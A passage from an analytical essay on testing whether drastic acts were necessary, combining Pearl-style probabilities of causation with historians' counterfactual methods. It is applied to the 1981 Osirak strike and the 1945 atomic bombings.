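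Tian and Pearl illustrate the bounds with an invented lawsuit. Mr A chose to take a drug for his symptoms and died, and the court wants to know whether the drug killed him. In a randomised trial, 16 of 1,000 patients given the drug died, compared with 14 of 1,000 who were not given it. This small difference suggests that the drug causes few deaths. Among patients who chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users died, compared with 28 of 1,000 non-users.

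Together, the two sets of data imply that the drug certainly killed Mr A. According to the trial, 14 in every 1,000 patients would die without the drug, which is 28 of the 2,000 patients in the other data set. In that set, 28 non-users died, so nobody who chose the drug would have died without it.

That certainty is fragile, though, because Tian and Pearl say they contrived the numbers, and their result holds only if sampling error is ignored. If 15 patients rather than 14 had died in the trial's untreated group, the lower bound would fall from 1 to 0 and we could conclude nothing about Mr A from the data. In *Probabilities of Causation*, Li and Pearl (2022) work through a simulated vaccine trial with 1,500 people in each group, the size they suggest for an accurate estimate. They estimate the share of people who would catch the virus without the vaccine but not with it. The trial alone puts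 this share between 0.05 and 0.52, and adding records of 1,500 people who chose for themselves whether to be vaccinated narrows it to between 0.33 and 0.41. Most disputes about drastic acts have far fewer cases to draw on.

### Three milder alternatives

So far this section has compared acting with not acting. Least-drastic necessity also requires that every milder alternative would have failed. Suppose that doing nothing would certainly have ended in disaster, that the drastic act worked, and that three milder options had chances of success of 30, 40 and 50 per cent.

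If those chances are independent, the probability that all three options would have failed is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21. If they aren't, it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. It is 0.5 if the weaker options work only in circumstances where the strongest also works, because all three then fail whenever the strongest does. It is 0 if, in every possible situation, at least one option works, which is possible here because the three chances add up to more than 100 per cent.

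The act was certainly necessary in the but-for sense, since doing nothing would have failed. The probability that it was necessary in the least-drastic sense is 0.21 if the options succeed or fail independently, and between 0 and 0.5 if we don't know how they are related.

The best single alternative would have failed half the time. That 0.5 is the risk facing someone who has time for only one milder attempt, and it is generally not the probability that the act was necessary in either sense. A critic can therefore be right that some milder course would probably have worked (a 79 per cent chance if the options are independent), while a defender is also right that nobody could have picked one with a better than even chance of working. The defender's reply is much weaker if there was time to try all three in turn and a failed attempt would not have spoiled the next.

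Shu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Identification of Probabilities of Causation*, derive bounds for questions like this, with several possible acts and several possible outcomes. In one of their invented examples, doctors want to know what share of patients would do well on one blood-pressure treatment, badly on another and only moderately on a third. They can't count these patients directly, because no patient can take all three treatments at once. Trial results alone put the share between 0.41 and 0.74. Adding records of patients who chose their own treatment narrows the range to between 0.509 and 0.588, so these patients must be a majority. The method can also bound the chance that several alternatives would all have failed. Shu and colleagues prove that their bounds are valid in general, but they have confirmed that the bounds are the tightest possible only for small problems, with three or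 four values for the act and the outcome.

### When another cause stands ready

The but-for test can mislead people about what an act did in cases of pre-emption, where either of two causes could have produced the outcome, but one operates and prevents the other from operating. The pumping and the forgotten sluice, which would otherwise have opened at dawn, are an example.

In overdetermination, both causes operate and either would have been enough. For example, one crew might pump while another opens the sluice by hand. If either action alone would have saved the dam, neither passes the but-for test, although the dam would have failed if neither crew had acted.

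Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* repairs the test by letting us hold some other facts fixed while we remove the act. Halpern later modified the definition so that those facts must keep their actual values, and *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses this version. In the pre-emption case, the sluice actually stayed shut. If we hold it shut and remove the pumping, the dam fails, so the pumping was a cause.

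In the overdetermination case the sluice was actually open, and if we hold it open, the pumping again appears to make no difference. Under the modified definition, the cause is therefore the pumping and the open sluice together, and each is part of it. The pumping is a cause by itself under the original definition, because there we can suppose the sluice was shut.

Philosophers and computer scientists have not settled on a final definition of a cause. Sander Beckers has proposed that a cause is a necessary member of some set of conditions that is enough for the outcome. The pumping qualifies because it was enough by itself. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, argues that the two main theories in Halpern and Pearl's tradition both violate a principle that any such theory should respect.

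The choice between these definitions matters less in disputes about necessity, because they all concern what caused the outcome, and the but-for test still correctly shows whether the act was needed. If the sluice was certain to open, the pumping's probability of necessity would fall from 0.2 to 0. If the sluice had only an even chance of opening, whatever the state of the crack, the probability would fall to 0.1.

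Overdetermination can lead to a more dangerous mistake. A council might learn that pumping was unnecessary and that opening the sluice was unnecessary, and decide to do neither next time. But each was unnecessary only because the council also did the other. Anyone judging a package of measures therefore has to ask whether the whole package was necessary, as well as each part. The same difficulty arises with the atomic bombings of August 1945 and the Soviet Union's entry into the war against Japan that month.

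### The 2003 European heat wave

Climate scientists have applied these methods to a single event. *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events* (Hannart, Pearl and colleagues, 2015) reworks an earlier study of Europe's summer 2003 heat wave. The "act" is human carbon dioxide emissions, and the outcome is a harm instead of an escape from harm, but the formulas are the same.

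The event is a summer in which the average European temperature was at least 1.6°C above normal. In climate simulations with emissions, such a summer came about once in 125 years, a probability of 0.008 in any given year. Without emissions, it came about once in 1,250 years, a probability of 0.0008. Assuming exogeneity and monotonicity, the probability of necessity is 1 − 0.0008/0.008 = 0.9, and the probability of sufficiency is only 0.0072. So the heat wave would very probably not have happened that year without the emissions, but the emissions were far from enough to guarantee it.

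Hannart and colleagues compare this to firing a gun in an apparently deserted place and hitting a person a kilometre away. The person would not have been injured without the shot, but such a shot would almost never injure anyone.

The answer changes if the event is at least one such summer in a 200-year industrial period, instead of one in 2003 specifically. They estimate its probability at 0.80 with emissions and 0.14 without, which makes the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency both about 0.8. To keep the arithmetic simple, they treat the climate as unchanging over the 200 years, which they admit is unrealistic.

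The figure of 0.9 is also uncertain. The simulations gave a range of 100 to 1,000 years between such summers with emissions, and 350 to 2,500 years without. Hannart and colleagues arbitrarily chose 125 and 1,250 years from those ranges to make the illustration clear. Choosing 100 and 350 would give a probability of necessity of 0.71, and 100 and 2,500 would give 0.96.

They suggest that the probability of necessity suits a court assigning blame, while the probability of sufficiency tends to matter more when people design or assess a policy, because it shows whether the policy will achieve its aim. That seems only partly right. A precaution that would certainly work may still be a waste of money if the chance of disaster is one in a billion. In the pumping example, the decision whether to act depended on the two costs and the nine-point gap in the chance of disaster, and neither probability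 alone gives that gap.

### One event without frequencies

Several papers from 2026 show how to narrow the bounds with extra knowledge. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (Xie and Li, 2026) turns whatever researchers know about the causes into constraints, even if they don't know the full causal diagram. A computer then finds the lowest and highest probabilities that satisfy all the constraints. For towns with cracked dams, the useful knowledge might be the age of each dam, which is a characteristic of the case, or how far the water fell after pumping, which is an intermediate step between act and outcome. *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge* (Shu, Lei and Li, 2026) uses the same two kinds of information to derive formulas for tighter bounds when there are more than two possible acts or outcomes.

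Many disputes are about how bad things would have been without the act, rather than whether a disaster would have happened. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) extends the probability of necessity to outcomes measured on a scale, such as the number of deaths. Its bounds narrow considerably if we assume that cases which would go relatively badly without the act would also tend to go relatively badly with it. This assumption is plausible for many dangers, but the data can't confirm it because nobody sees both outcomes for the same case.

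All of this work still starts from frequencies, which a single historical event doesn't provide. The event is one case in which people acted and the outcome followed. One such case is hardly enough to estimate P(y | x), and P(y | x′) can't be estimated at all without otherwise similar cases in which people didn't act. Without other evidence, the probability of necessity could be anything from 0 to 1.

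People can try to supply the missing evidence from comparable cases, but they must decide which cases are comparable. The failure rate for all earth dams is far lower than the rate for earth dams with a fresh crack after a week of rain. A narrower group is more relevant but contains fewer cases. Tian and Pearl add that for decisions about what to do next, background conditions must also stay the same from when the data were collected to when the act takes place. They think this assumption is reasonable for machines and patients, but less so for economies, where new shocks keep arriving. Wars and political crises are surely at least as changeable.

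Simulation is another substitute. Hannart and colleagues had to rely on it because there is no sample of Earths to observe, and they could build their model on physical laws. Even so, they note that researchers can usually do only 10 to 100 runs, far too few to count an event that happens once in centuries, and that errors in the model carry over into the result. Simulating a political decision would be harder, because nobody has equations of that quality for how a cabinet responds to an ultimatum.

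We can still use the formulas to check whether someone's claims are consistent. Suppose a defender says that a drastic act was 90 per cent likely to have been necessary and almost certain to work. If nothing else links the decision to act with the outcome, the upper bound implies that the defender must also put the chance of disaster without the act at about 90 per cent. A defender who thinks that chance was only one in three has to give up the claim of necessity and argue instead that the act was worth the harm it caused.

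## How historians test what-if claims

Historians asking whether a drastic act was necessary usually have only one event to study, with no set of similar cases from which to calculate frequencies. They therefore rely on documents and general knowledge of how people and states behave. Many historians have doubted that this evidence can support any claim about what would have happened if people had acted differently.

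The political scientist Jack Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, collects objections to counterfactual history. The philosopher Michael Oakeshott called it "a monstrous incursion of science into the world of history", and the historian E. H. Carr dismissed it as a parlour game. In Levy's summary, critics object that historians choose their turning points arbitrarily, speculate about what would have followed, and favour the story that suits their own opinions. The historian Richard Evans makes the last objection too, and finds wishful thinking throughout the genre. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, also lists E. P. Thompson and A. J. P. Taylor among the opponents. An ancient example lends some support to the suspicion that counterfactuals serve their writers' opinions. The Roman historian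 Livy argued that Alexander the Great would have lost if he had invaded Rome, which some scholars read as a veiled attack on the idea that great men make history.

The usual reply is that historians can't explain events without counterfactuals. The sociologist Max Weber argued in 1905 that we find the real causes of an event by constructing unreal ones. The political scientist James Fearon later argued that when people disagree about which of several causes mattered more, they are disagreeing about which what-if scenario is more plausible. Carr himself wrote that the study of history is a study of causes. Lebow points out that Carr also claimed Stalin hijacked the Bolshevik Revolution, which implies that socialism would have developed differently without Stalin.

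Levy qualifies the reply slightly, because a historian who says only that one cause was enough to produce an outcome isn't claiming anything about what would have happened without it. Another cause might have been enough too. But whether an act was necessary depends on what would have happened without it, so a historian who rejects all counterfactuals can describe a drastic act in detail but can't say whether it was needed.

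Lebow argues that factual and counterfactual history differ only in degree. He and Janice Gross Stein searched archives in four countries and interviewed former officials for a book on Cold War crises, but found no hard evidence of the motives behind some of Kennedy's and Khrushchev's key decisions. Ordinary history, too, relies heavily on inference. But historians could still learn what Khrushchev wanted from a newly opened archive, whereas they can never find records of a war that didn't happen.

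The charge of self-serving history is harder to answer, because the verdict can depend on which alternative the historian chooses for comparison. Lebow gives the example of the Allied victory of 1918. People in London or Washington tend to count it as good because it stopped Germany from dominating Europe, but for Polish Jews it was a disaster, because a victorious Germany would almost certainly not have produced Hitler. Several scholars have therefore proposed rules to make it harder for historians to pick whichever alternative gives the answer they want.

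### Alternatives that nobody considered

The historian Niall Ferguson proposed the best-known restriction on what-if claims. He argued that historians should discuss only alternatives that people considered at the time, as shown by surviving documents. This rule stops critics from assuming a cabinet had an idea that somebody thought of forty years later.

Niall Ferguson argues that historians should consider only those alternatives that people at the time are recorded as having considered. Lebow thinks this rule is too restrictive. It excludes accidents, illnesses, impulses and oversights, so historians couldn't ask what would have happened if Archduke Franz Ferdinand's car had kept to its planned route in Sarajevo in 1914 and he had survived. It also favours people who kept records and felt safe enough to write down what they thought. Ferguson doesn't follow the rule consistently. He argues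 that a more heavily armed Germany might have averted the First World War, though by Lebow's account the German chancellor never seriously considered the army expansion this would have required.

Ferguson's rule is a bigger problem when the question is whether a drastic act was necessary. Critics often call an act unnecessary because they think the decision-makers overlooked a milder option, and historians who follow the rule must dismiss that complaint without examining it. The historian Paul Schroeder offers a better version, in which historians also consider possibilities that contemporaries failed to see, and ask what else they could have done in the circumstances and what would likely have happened.

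Levy adds that historians should find out why people neglected the option. If a message went astray in a system that normally worked, we need to change very little of the past to imagine leaders taking the option. We need to change much more if they ignored it because they thought it would cost too much or that the state lacked the means. But these reasons don't settle whether the intervention was necessary, because the leaders may have been wrong. Suppose a mayor never thought of siphoning water from the reservoir because the fire brigade's out-of-date inventory listed no siphons. Siphoning was a real alternative only if the brigade actually had siphons.

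### Six tests

Levy credits the first systematic set of rules to Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*. They proposed six.

A what-if claim must first be clear about what changes, what follows, and how the change leads to the result. "Without the assassination at Sarajevo there would have been no war" is too vague. As Levy points out, the assassin Gavrilo Princip might have missed, killed only the archduke's wife, or never fired, and Austria-Hungary might have reacted differently in each case. The claim also doesn't specify whether "war" means a local war with Serbia or a world war, or how long peace would have lasted. "If both of Princip's shots had missed, no world war would have begun in 1914" is clear enough, whether or not it is true.

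The assumptions also have to be consistent with each other, as Goodman's cotenability condition requires. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the American economy would have grown almost as fast without railways, partly because Americans would have had a strong incentive to invent the internal combustion engine sooner. Jon Elster objected that people who could build cars could have built railways too. Fogel's claim could pass this test if it started from a different assumption, for example that a law blocked railways but left rival technologies alone.

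The third test is the minimal-rewrite rule, which limits how much a what-if may change history at the start but lets the consequences be as large as the evidence allows. An Al Gore presidency in 2003 passes, because a few disputed ballots in Florida would have been enough to produce one. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 does not, because whatever had made the country democratic would have changed so much else that nobody could tell whether democracy itself had prevented the Cold War.

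Tetlock and Belkin next require a what-if claim to be consistent with well-established theory. The claim that water would have pressed less hard on a dam if crews had lowered the reservoir passes because it follows from physics. Ferguson's claim that a stronger Germany would have been more peaceful fails, since Lebow can find no grounds for it. A larger army might just as easily have made German leaders more confident of winning.

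Historians also test whether a what-if claim is consistent with established statistics. The historian Jay Winter met this test by using pre-war life-insurance records to estimate how many British men of each age would have died between 1914 and 1918 without the war, and comparing the estimates with the actual deaths. Claims that Western threats prevented attacks during the Cold War have often failed it, because researchers took them from data sets that, according to Lebow and Stein, counted cases as successes on ideological grounds.

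Finally, the generalisation behind a claim must be "projectable", meaning that people can also use it to make testable predictions about real cases. For example, the claim that a different leader would have kept a country out of a war assumes that individual leaders make a difference. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken tested this assumption by comparing successful assassination attempts with failed ones, and found that only the successful ones affected the likelihood of war. By contrast, many American scholars claimed during the Cold War that a naturally expansionist Soviet Union would have gone further if the West had been weaker. Richard Herrmann and Michael Fischerkeller found that scholars had stated neither this theory nor its rival, that the Soviet Union was acting defensively, in a form that evidence could refute.

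A claim can pass every test and still be false, and two contradictory claims can sometimes both pass, so the tests are better for ruling out bad arguments than for choosing between good ones.

### Disagreements over the rules

Lebow thinks the requirements about theory and statistics are too strict, because international relations has no established laws for what-if claims to be consistent with. Its theories also deal mostly with large structures, such as the number of great powers, which no small change to the past could alter. A historian who follows the theory test may therefore have to break the minimal-rewrite rule. The most believable small changes, such as an illness or an undelivered message, lie outside any theory of politics. Lebow doesn't count this as a weakness, and notes that epidemiologists studying HIV try out arbitrary infection rates to see which measures would limit its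 spread, without being asked to derive those rates from a theory.

He proposes eight criteria of his own for what he calls plausible-world counterfactuals, which start from something that could realistically have happened. He keeps clarity, consistency and the minimal rewrite, and reduces the theory test to a duty to state which theories or findings an argument uses. The other four deal with the ways in which a change spreads:

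- Whatever made the change possible must not undermine the argument.
- Historians should keep track of how unlikely a long chain of steps becomes.
- They should ask what else the change would have altered.
- They should ask whether later events would have brought history back to its old course.

If Richard Nixon had won the 1960 presidential election, which he narrowly lost, he would probably have sent American forces to rescue the failing Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. If that had brought down Castro, there would have been no communist Cuba to put Soviet missiles in, so Nixon would not have faced the 1962 crisis in which he might have bombed the missiles instead of blockading the island as Kennedy did. History might also return to its course after a change. Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker argue that the Spanish Armada could have conquered England in 1588, but that England would have broken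 free fairly soon under Philip II's less capable successor.

Some what-if proposals fail because they depend on conditions that didn't exist at the time. For example, historians have suggested that public health measures could have greatly reduced deaths from the Black Death. Fourteenth-century authorities would have had to know that human action affects the spread of disease, and have had the power to stop trade over merchants' objections. Critics who propose a milder alternative to a drastic act should likewise check whether the people involved had the knowledge and power to carry it out.

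A scenario that needs five steps, each with an even chance, has a probability of about 3 per cent, and one that needs eight has a probability of 0.4 per cent. But a milder course's chance of success includes every way it could have succeeded. A defender of a drastic act would misuse the warning about long chains by multiplying the chances along one detailed path and concluding that the milder course would almost certainly have failed. Lebow asks historians to say whether they are predicting one particular world, a group of similar worlds, or any world other than ours. Historians who claim that something milder would have worked are normally predicting a group of similar worlds.

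Levy treats counterfactuals as one tool of causal inference, to be used alongside comparisons with other cases. He combines the tests of theory, statistics and projectability into one, and accepts other evidence where there are no statistics. He holds up as a model Frank Harvey's study of whether Al Gore would have invaded Iraq as president. No statistical pattern could have answered that question, but Harvey drew useful evidence from Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers, the failures of American intelligence, public opinion and how Gore would probably have dealt with Saddam Hussein. He concluded that Gore would probably have gone to war too.

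Levy also wants what-if claims to start from accurate conditions and cover short time spans. Like Lebow, he wants historians to look for later events that would have led to the same outcome anyway. The presidential adviser McGeorge Bundy made this kind of argument when people said that a Vietcong attack on the base at Pleiku in 1965 had drawn the United States deeper into Vietnam. He replied that Pleikus were like streetcars, and another would have come along soon.

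His last requirement is to test each scenario against its rivals. Lebow argues that if Franz Ferdinand had lived, growing Russian power would have forced the German army to adopt a defensive strategy by 1917, making war much less likely. Levy answers that German leaders could foresee this and would have had a strong motive to fight before it happened. The same objection applies to many milder alternatives. An opponent will use any extra time, so anyone who claims that patience would have worked has to explain what the opponent would have done in the meantime.

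### Splitting the path into links

Historians usually try to establish causes by process tracing, which means documenting each step between a supposed cause and its outcome. For example, they might document that a message arrived, a minister read it and changed an order, and a fleet turned back. Lebow says the method works best for decisions by individuals, when there is enough evidence of their motives and calculations. Even then it may not show which of several causes mattered most.

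A path that nobody took leaves no trail of evidence, and Levy concludes that historians must rely more on theory to study it. They can still break the path into steps and look for evidence about each, because many steps depend on things that did exist. An engineer can say what a machine was able to do, and a contract shows what a supplier had promised. Governments sometimes leave records of what they intended to do in various contingencies, though Levy warns against taking these at face value. Historians have used German documents in this way to work out when, if ever, Britain and France could still have deterred Hitler by threatening war.

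Splitting the path into steps also shows which parts of an argument are documented and which are guesswork. Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor is a good test case because both sides tell confident stories about it and several of the Iraqi scientists involved have since given their own accounts.

### The strike on Osirak

In 1975 France agreed to supply Iraq with a 70-megawatt research reactor and a smaller one. Iraq had wanted a type that was better at making plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, but France did not supply it. Israel tried milder measures before bombing the reactor. According to the news site FlaglerLive, Israel failed to persuade France and the United States to halt the project. In April 1979 Israeli agents damaged the reactor cores with explosives at a French plant near Toulouse. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the larger reactor before it started operating.

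Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it fought the American-led coalition in 1991, and many people credit the strike. The political scientist Dan Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, quotes several of them. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, thought it had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, a former American official, claimed only that the delay was just long enough to prevent Iraq from ever getting a bomb. For Osirak itself to have given Iraq a bomb in time for the Gulf War, all of the following would have had to be true:

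1. The reactor could make enough plutonium.
2. France kept supplying suitable fuel.
3. Iraq hid what it was doing from inspectors and French technicians.
4. Iraqi scientists turned the plutonium into a working weapon by January 1991.

The reactor's design is documented, but the reactor never ran, so its output is an estimate. The estimates Reiter collects differ enormously. The last column of the table shows how long each rate would take to yield 5 kilograms. That amount would be enough only for a more sophisticated bomb design, which Iraq may not have been able to build.

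| Source of estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to reach 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqis, late 1979 | about 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | about 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | about 8 kg | 7½ months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, who defends the strike | 25 kg | 10 weeks |

The CIA thought that surrounding the core with extra uranium could raise the output to 10 kilograms a year, but that inspectors or the French would notice. The US Congressional Research Service estimated that one warhead would most likely take 10 to 30 years. The first link is therefore possible on most estimates but very doubtful on the Research Service's.

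The second link depends on what France would have done. In 1980 it had delivered about 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium to Iraq. It wanted to switch to a fuel called Caramel, which was much less suitable for making plutonium, but Iraq had refused. France insisted on the switch only after the strike, and Tamsett repeats a claim that the strike was why. Reiter knows of no solid evidence for that. He suggests that France might have insisted anyway, because François Mitterrand, who favoured tighter export controls, had become president in May 1981, but this is also a guess.

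Reiter's case is strongest on the third link. French technicians were at the site continuously and filed daily reports. Making enough plutonium for one weapon would have required some 1,200 separate movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool. Sceptics point out that Iraq shut out inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for a few months in 1980, after an Iranian air raid, but some French technicians stayed, and the agency later accounted for all the fuel. Reiter's case is more speculative about what would have followed detection, because he has to predict that France would have cut off the fuel. He also expects that cameras would have been installed, though nobody had yet agreed the details of inspection for the unfinished reactor. The contract guaranteed access for French technicians only until 1989, so his case is weaker for the final period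 before the Gulf War.

For the fourth link, there is good evidence of what Iraq actually achieved. By 1991 its scientists had still not fully solved several weapon design problems, including the explosive lenses that squeeze the core and the device that starts the chain reaction. The claim that they would have been no further along without the strike is an inference, but a reasonable one, because the programme was much smaller before the strike.

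Osirak itself would probably not have given Iraq a bomb by 1991. Some critics make the bolder claim that the strike brought an Iraqi bomb closer. They point first to the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom Saddam had imprisoned in 1979. Saddam brought him back to work in September 1981 and, according to Jafar's memoir, told him the aim was now to secretly build a nuclear weapon. Reiter writes that the programme then grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These figures come partly from Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist whom Saddam's son-in-law called a "professional liar", so they are best treated as rough. The growth itself is easier to believe. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* reports that United Nations inspectors who entered Iraq after the 1991 war were surprised by the programme's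 extent.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) and found that the strike on the Osirak reactor had mixed effects. In her account, it set off a secret weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. A decade later, Iraq was nonetheless on the verge of being able to build a bomb. *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, in The National Interest, summarises her view of the programme before the strike as basically drifting.

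Reiter, by contrast, citing Hamza, says that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon as early as December 1979. If he did, the strike enlarged an existing effort instead of creating one. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2005) reports that the Iraqi scientists unanimously denied in memoirs and interviews that Osirak was part of a secret weapons programme. Hamza's account seems to contradict that claim of unanimity, and people describing a banned programme decades later are not neutral witnesses.

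In the International Security policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer adds that Iraq intended Osirak to provide the know-how for a later reactor, free of inspections and better suited to making plutonium. This makes Osirak less of an immediate threat, but it also makes it less certain that Iraq would have stayed harmless without the Israeli strike. A secret programme might have followed anyway, a few years later. Reiter concedes that successful inspections could have pushed Iraq into secrecy, but argues that the strike probably made this happen sooner. The claim that the strike accelerated an Iraqi bomb depends on this difference in timing, which nobody can document.

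Another argument in the strike's defence, made by Tamsett, is that losing Osirak forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which brought supply and engineering problems it could not overcome. The switch also used up money and people that Iraq could have put into secret plutonium reactors. Reiter replies that Iraq did start work on such a reactor in 1985, probably only because it had lost Osirak, but never got beyond theoretical studies. He also thinks Tamsett underrates Iraq's progress on uranium. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge for enriching uranium and plans for 1,000 more. Jafar expected these to be ready by 1993 or 1994, with enough material for one bomb.

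Those dates matter for Pollack's claim. Iraq ran out of time because its 1990 invasion of Kuwait led to the war and the inspections that ended the programme. Israel could not have counted on that when it struck Osirak in 1981. If Saddam had stayed out of Kuwait, people might now say that the strike led to Iraq getting the bomb.

Israel still had reason to be alarmed. Saddam had said publicly in 1975 that buying the French reactors was the first step towards an Arab atomic weapon, and Israel's own estimate of the plutonium was high. On the facts, though, it is hard to defend the strike as the least drastic course that would have worked, because that would require showing that inspections and French control of the fuel would have failed.

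Statistics from other attacks offer limited help. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, surveys cases in which countries bombed nuclear facilities or considered doing so, and describes such attacks as relatively rare. Braut-Hegghammer counts arguably only three targeted attacks: Osirak, a wartime campaign against a heavy-water plant in Norway, and Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected Syrian reactor. A wider count that includes other wartime raids gives 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. The peacetime strikes delayed the target's programme only modestly. The wartime raids did less because attackers often missed or didn't know where the important sites were. These averages can't show what would have happened in Iraq, particularly since governments choose which programmes to attack.

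The successful strikes in that count came well before a nuclear threat was imminent. At that stage the evidence of danger is weakest and the most time remains to try something milder, so the strikes most likely to work are also the hardest to justify as necessary.

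## Records of the people who decided: the atomic bombings of 1945

Historians have far better records for the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki than for Osirak. They can read diaries, minutes and secret telegrams that people on both sides wrote before knowing how the war would end. Historians still disagree about whether the bombings were necessary, partly because so much happened within three weeks.

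| Date in 1945 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 July | The United States, Britain and China issue the Potsdam Declaration. It demands the unconditional surrender of Japan's armed forces and does not mention the emperor. |
| 28 July | Japan's prime minister, Kantaro Suzuki, says his government will ignore it. |
| 6 August | An American plane drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. |
| 9 August | Soviet troops invade Japanese-held Manchuria just after midnight. Later that morning a second atomic bomb hits Nagasaki. |
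| 10 August | Japan offers to surrender if the emperor keeps his powers. President Truman forbids further atomic bombing without his permission. |
| 11 August | The Americans reply that the emperor would be subject to the Allied commander. |
| 14 August | Emperor Hirohito decides to accept. Junior officers attempt a coup that night and fail. |
| 15 August | Japanese radio broadcasts the emperor's announcement of surrender. |

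FOX6's *Hiroshima and Nagasaki* puts the deaths by the end of 1945 at 140,000 in Hiroshima and 70,000 in Nagasaki. The historian Barton Bernstein (2023), in *Interpreting Atomic Bomb History*, says nobody can know the exact numbers and mentions totals from just over 110,000 to nearly 200,000.

By the summer of 1945, almost everyone in Washington expected Japan to lose. According to Bernstein, they did not know how soon, on what terms, or whether it would take a bloody invasion. American commanders planned to land on Kyushu, the southernmost of Japan's main islands, on 1 November. A milder course that brought surrender at the end of October would have avoided that landing but prolonged the war by eleven weeks.

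Many of the people who would have died in those weeks were civilians in the parts of Asia that Japan occupied. Bernstein cites Robert Newman's estimate of about 100,000 deaths a week. American Heritage's *Hiroshima Re-reconsidered* (2025) calls Newman's defence of the bombings persuasive. At Newman's rate, 1.1 million people would have died in eleven weeks, and the deaths would have matched those from both bombs in about two. The estimate is rough, and nobody knows whether the rate would have held. But even at half that rate, an alternative that delayed the surrender by more than a month or so would have led to more deaths than the bombs did.

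### Who said it, and when

People who call the bombings unnecessary often quote senior American officers. Admiral William Leahy, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in 1950 that the bombs had been of no material help. General Dwight Eisenhower said he had told Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, the same thing in July 1945.

Bernstein searched the diaries and minutes from before Hiroshima and found no good evidence that Leahy, Eisenhower or the other officers most often quoted had opposed using the bomb. Leahy and Admiral Ernest King, the head of the navy, supported the Kyushu landing at a White House meeting on 18 June. After Nagasaki, Admiral Chester Nimitz and General Curtis LeMay both wanted to drop more atomic bombs. After the war, most of these men had a reason to say that their own service had already beaten Japan.

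Eisenhower's case is less clear. History News Network's *New Information Spotlights General Dwight D. Eisenhower's Early Misgivings* reports that in 2015 the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, released a diary that it says confirms Eisenhower's early misgivings. He could have had misgivings without telling Stimson, whose own diary describes their July conversation very differently. According to the Archive, General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, is the only high official with recorded doubts before Hiroshima about using the bomb on cities.

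American officers were poorly placed to know what would have made Japan surrender. The best evidence comes from Japanese leaders, but they destroyed masses of documents at the end of the war because they feared war crimes trials. American codebreakers, however, had been reading their telegrams for years. As the historian Richard Frank points out in *Ending the Asia-Pacific War* (2015), American archives therefore hold Japanese messages whose senders had no idea the enemy would see them.

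### Using the bomb differently

Two months before Hiroshima, a committee of scientists in Chicago led by the Nobel laureate James Franck proposed first demonstrating the bomb to the world on a barren island. The physicist Leo Szilard gathered dozens of signatures for a similar petition, which never reached Truman. J. Robert Oppenheimer and three other leading physicists on the bomb project replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. In *Danger and Survival* (1988), the former presidential adviser McGeorge Bundy suggested that neutral observers could have watched the July test in New Mexico and warned Japan.

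A demonstration would have killed few people or none. It would have used up one of the two bombs then available, but the historian Alex Wellerstein (2015) notes in *Were there alternatives to the atomic bombings?* that a third would have been ready by the end of August and three or four more in September. The Americans could therefore have tried a demonstration and still bombed cities well before November. But a demonstration probably wouldn't have made Japan surrender by itself. The destruction of Hiroshima was far more frightening than an explosion on an island would have been, yet three days later half of Japan's leading council still wanted to hold out for better terms.

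The Americans could also have chosen a less populated target. In 1943 planners had discussed Truk, a Japanese naval base in the Pacific, but by 1945 it no longer mattered. Bernstein imagines an attack on a large complex of war factories, which might have killed a few thousand obvious civilians and many more factory workers. Marshall had told colleagues in May that he was uneasy about aiming at civilians, and Truman wrote in his diary on 25 July that the target would be a military one. The men who actually picked the targets made no attempt to spare civilians. They wanted the bomb's first use to look spectacular, and Hiroshima suited them because earlier raids had left it intact. (A Tokyo court ruled in 1963, in the Shimoda case, that the bombings broke international law.)

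Bombing a military target would have taken no longer. According to American Heritage (2023), conventional raids in the spring of 1945 killed at least 200,000 people without forcing a surrender. Perhaps the new kind of weapon shocked Japan's leaders, rather than the number of dead. If so, bombing a naval base or an arsenal might have had the same effect. Historians have found no document that settles this.

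### A promise about the emperor

Stimson and Winston Churchill urged Truman to say that Japan could keep its emperor. The Joint Chiefs wanted the Potsdam Declaration to promise that the Japanese people could choose their own form of government, subject to guarantees against further aggression. Truman refused, on the advice of his Secretary of State, James Byrnes. In his study of how the war ended, Leon Sigal attributes the refusal to Truman and Byrnes's fear of the reaction at home.

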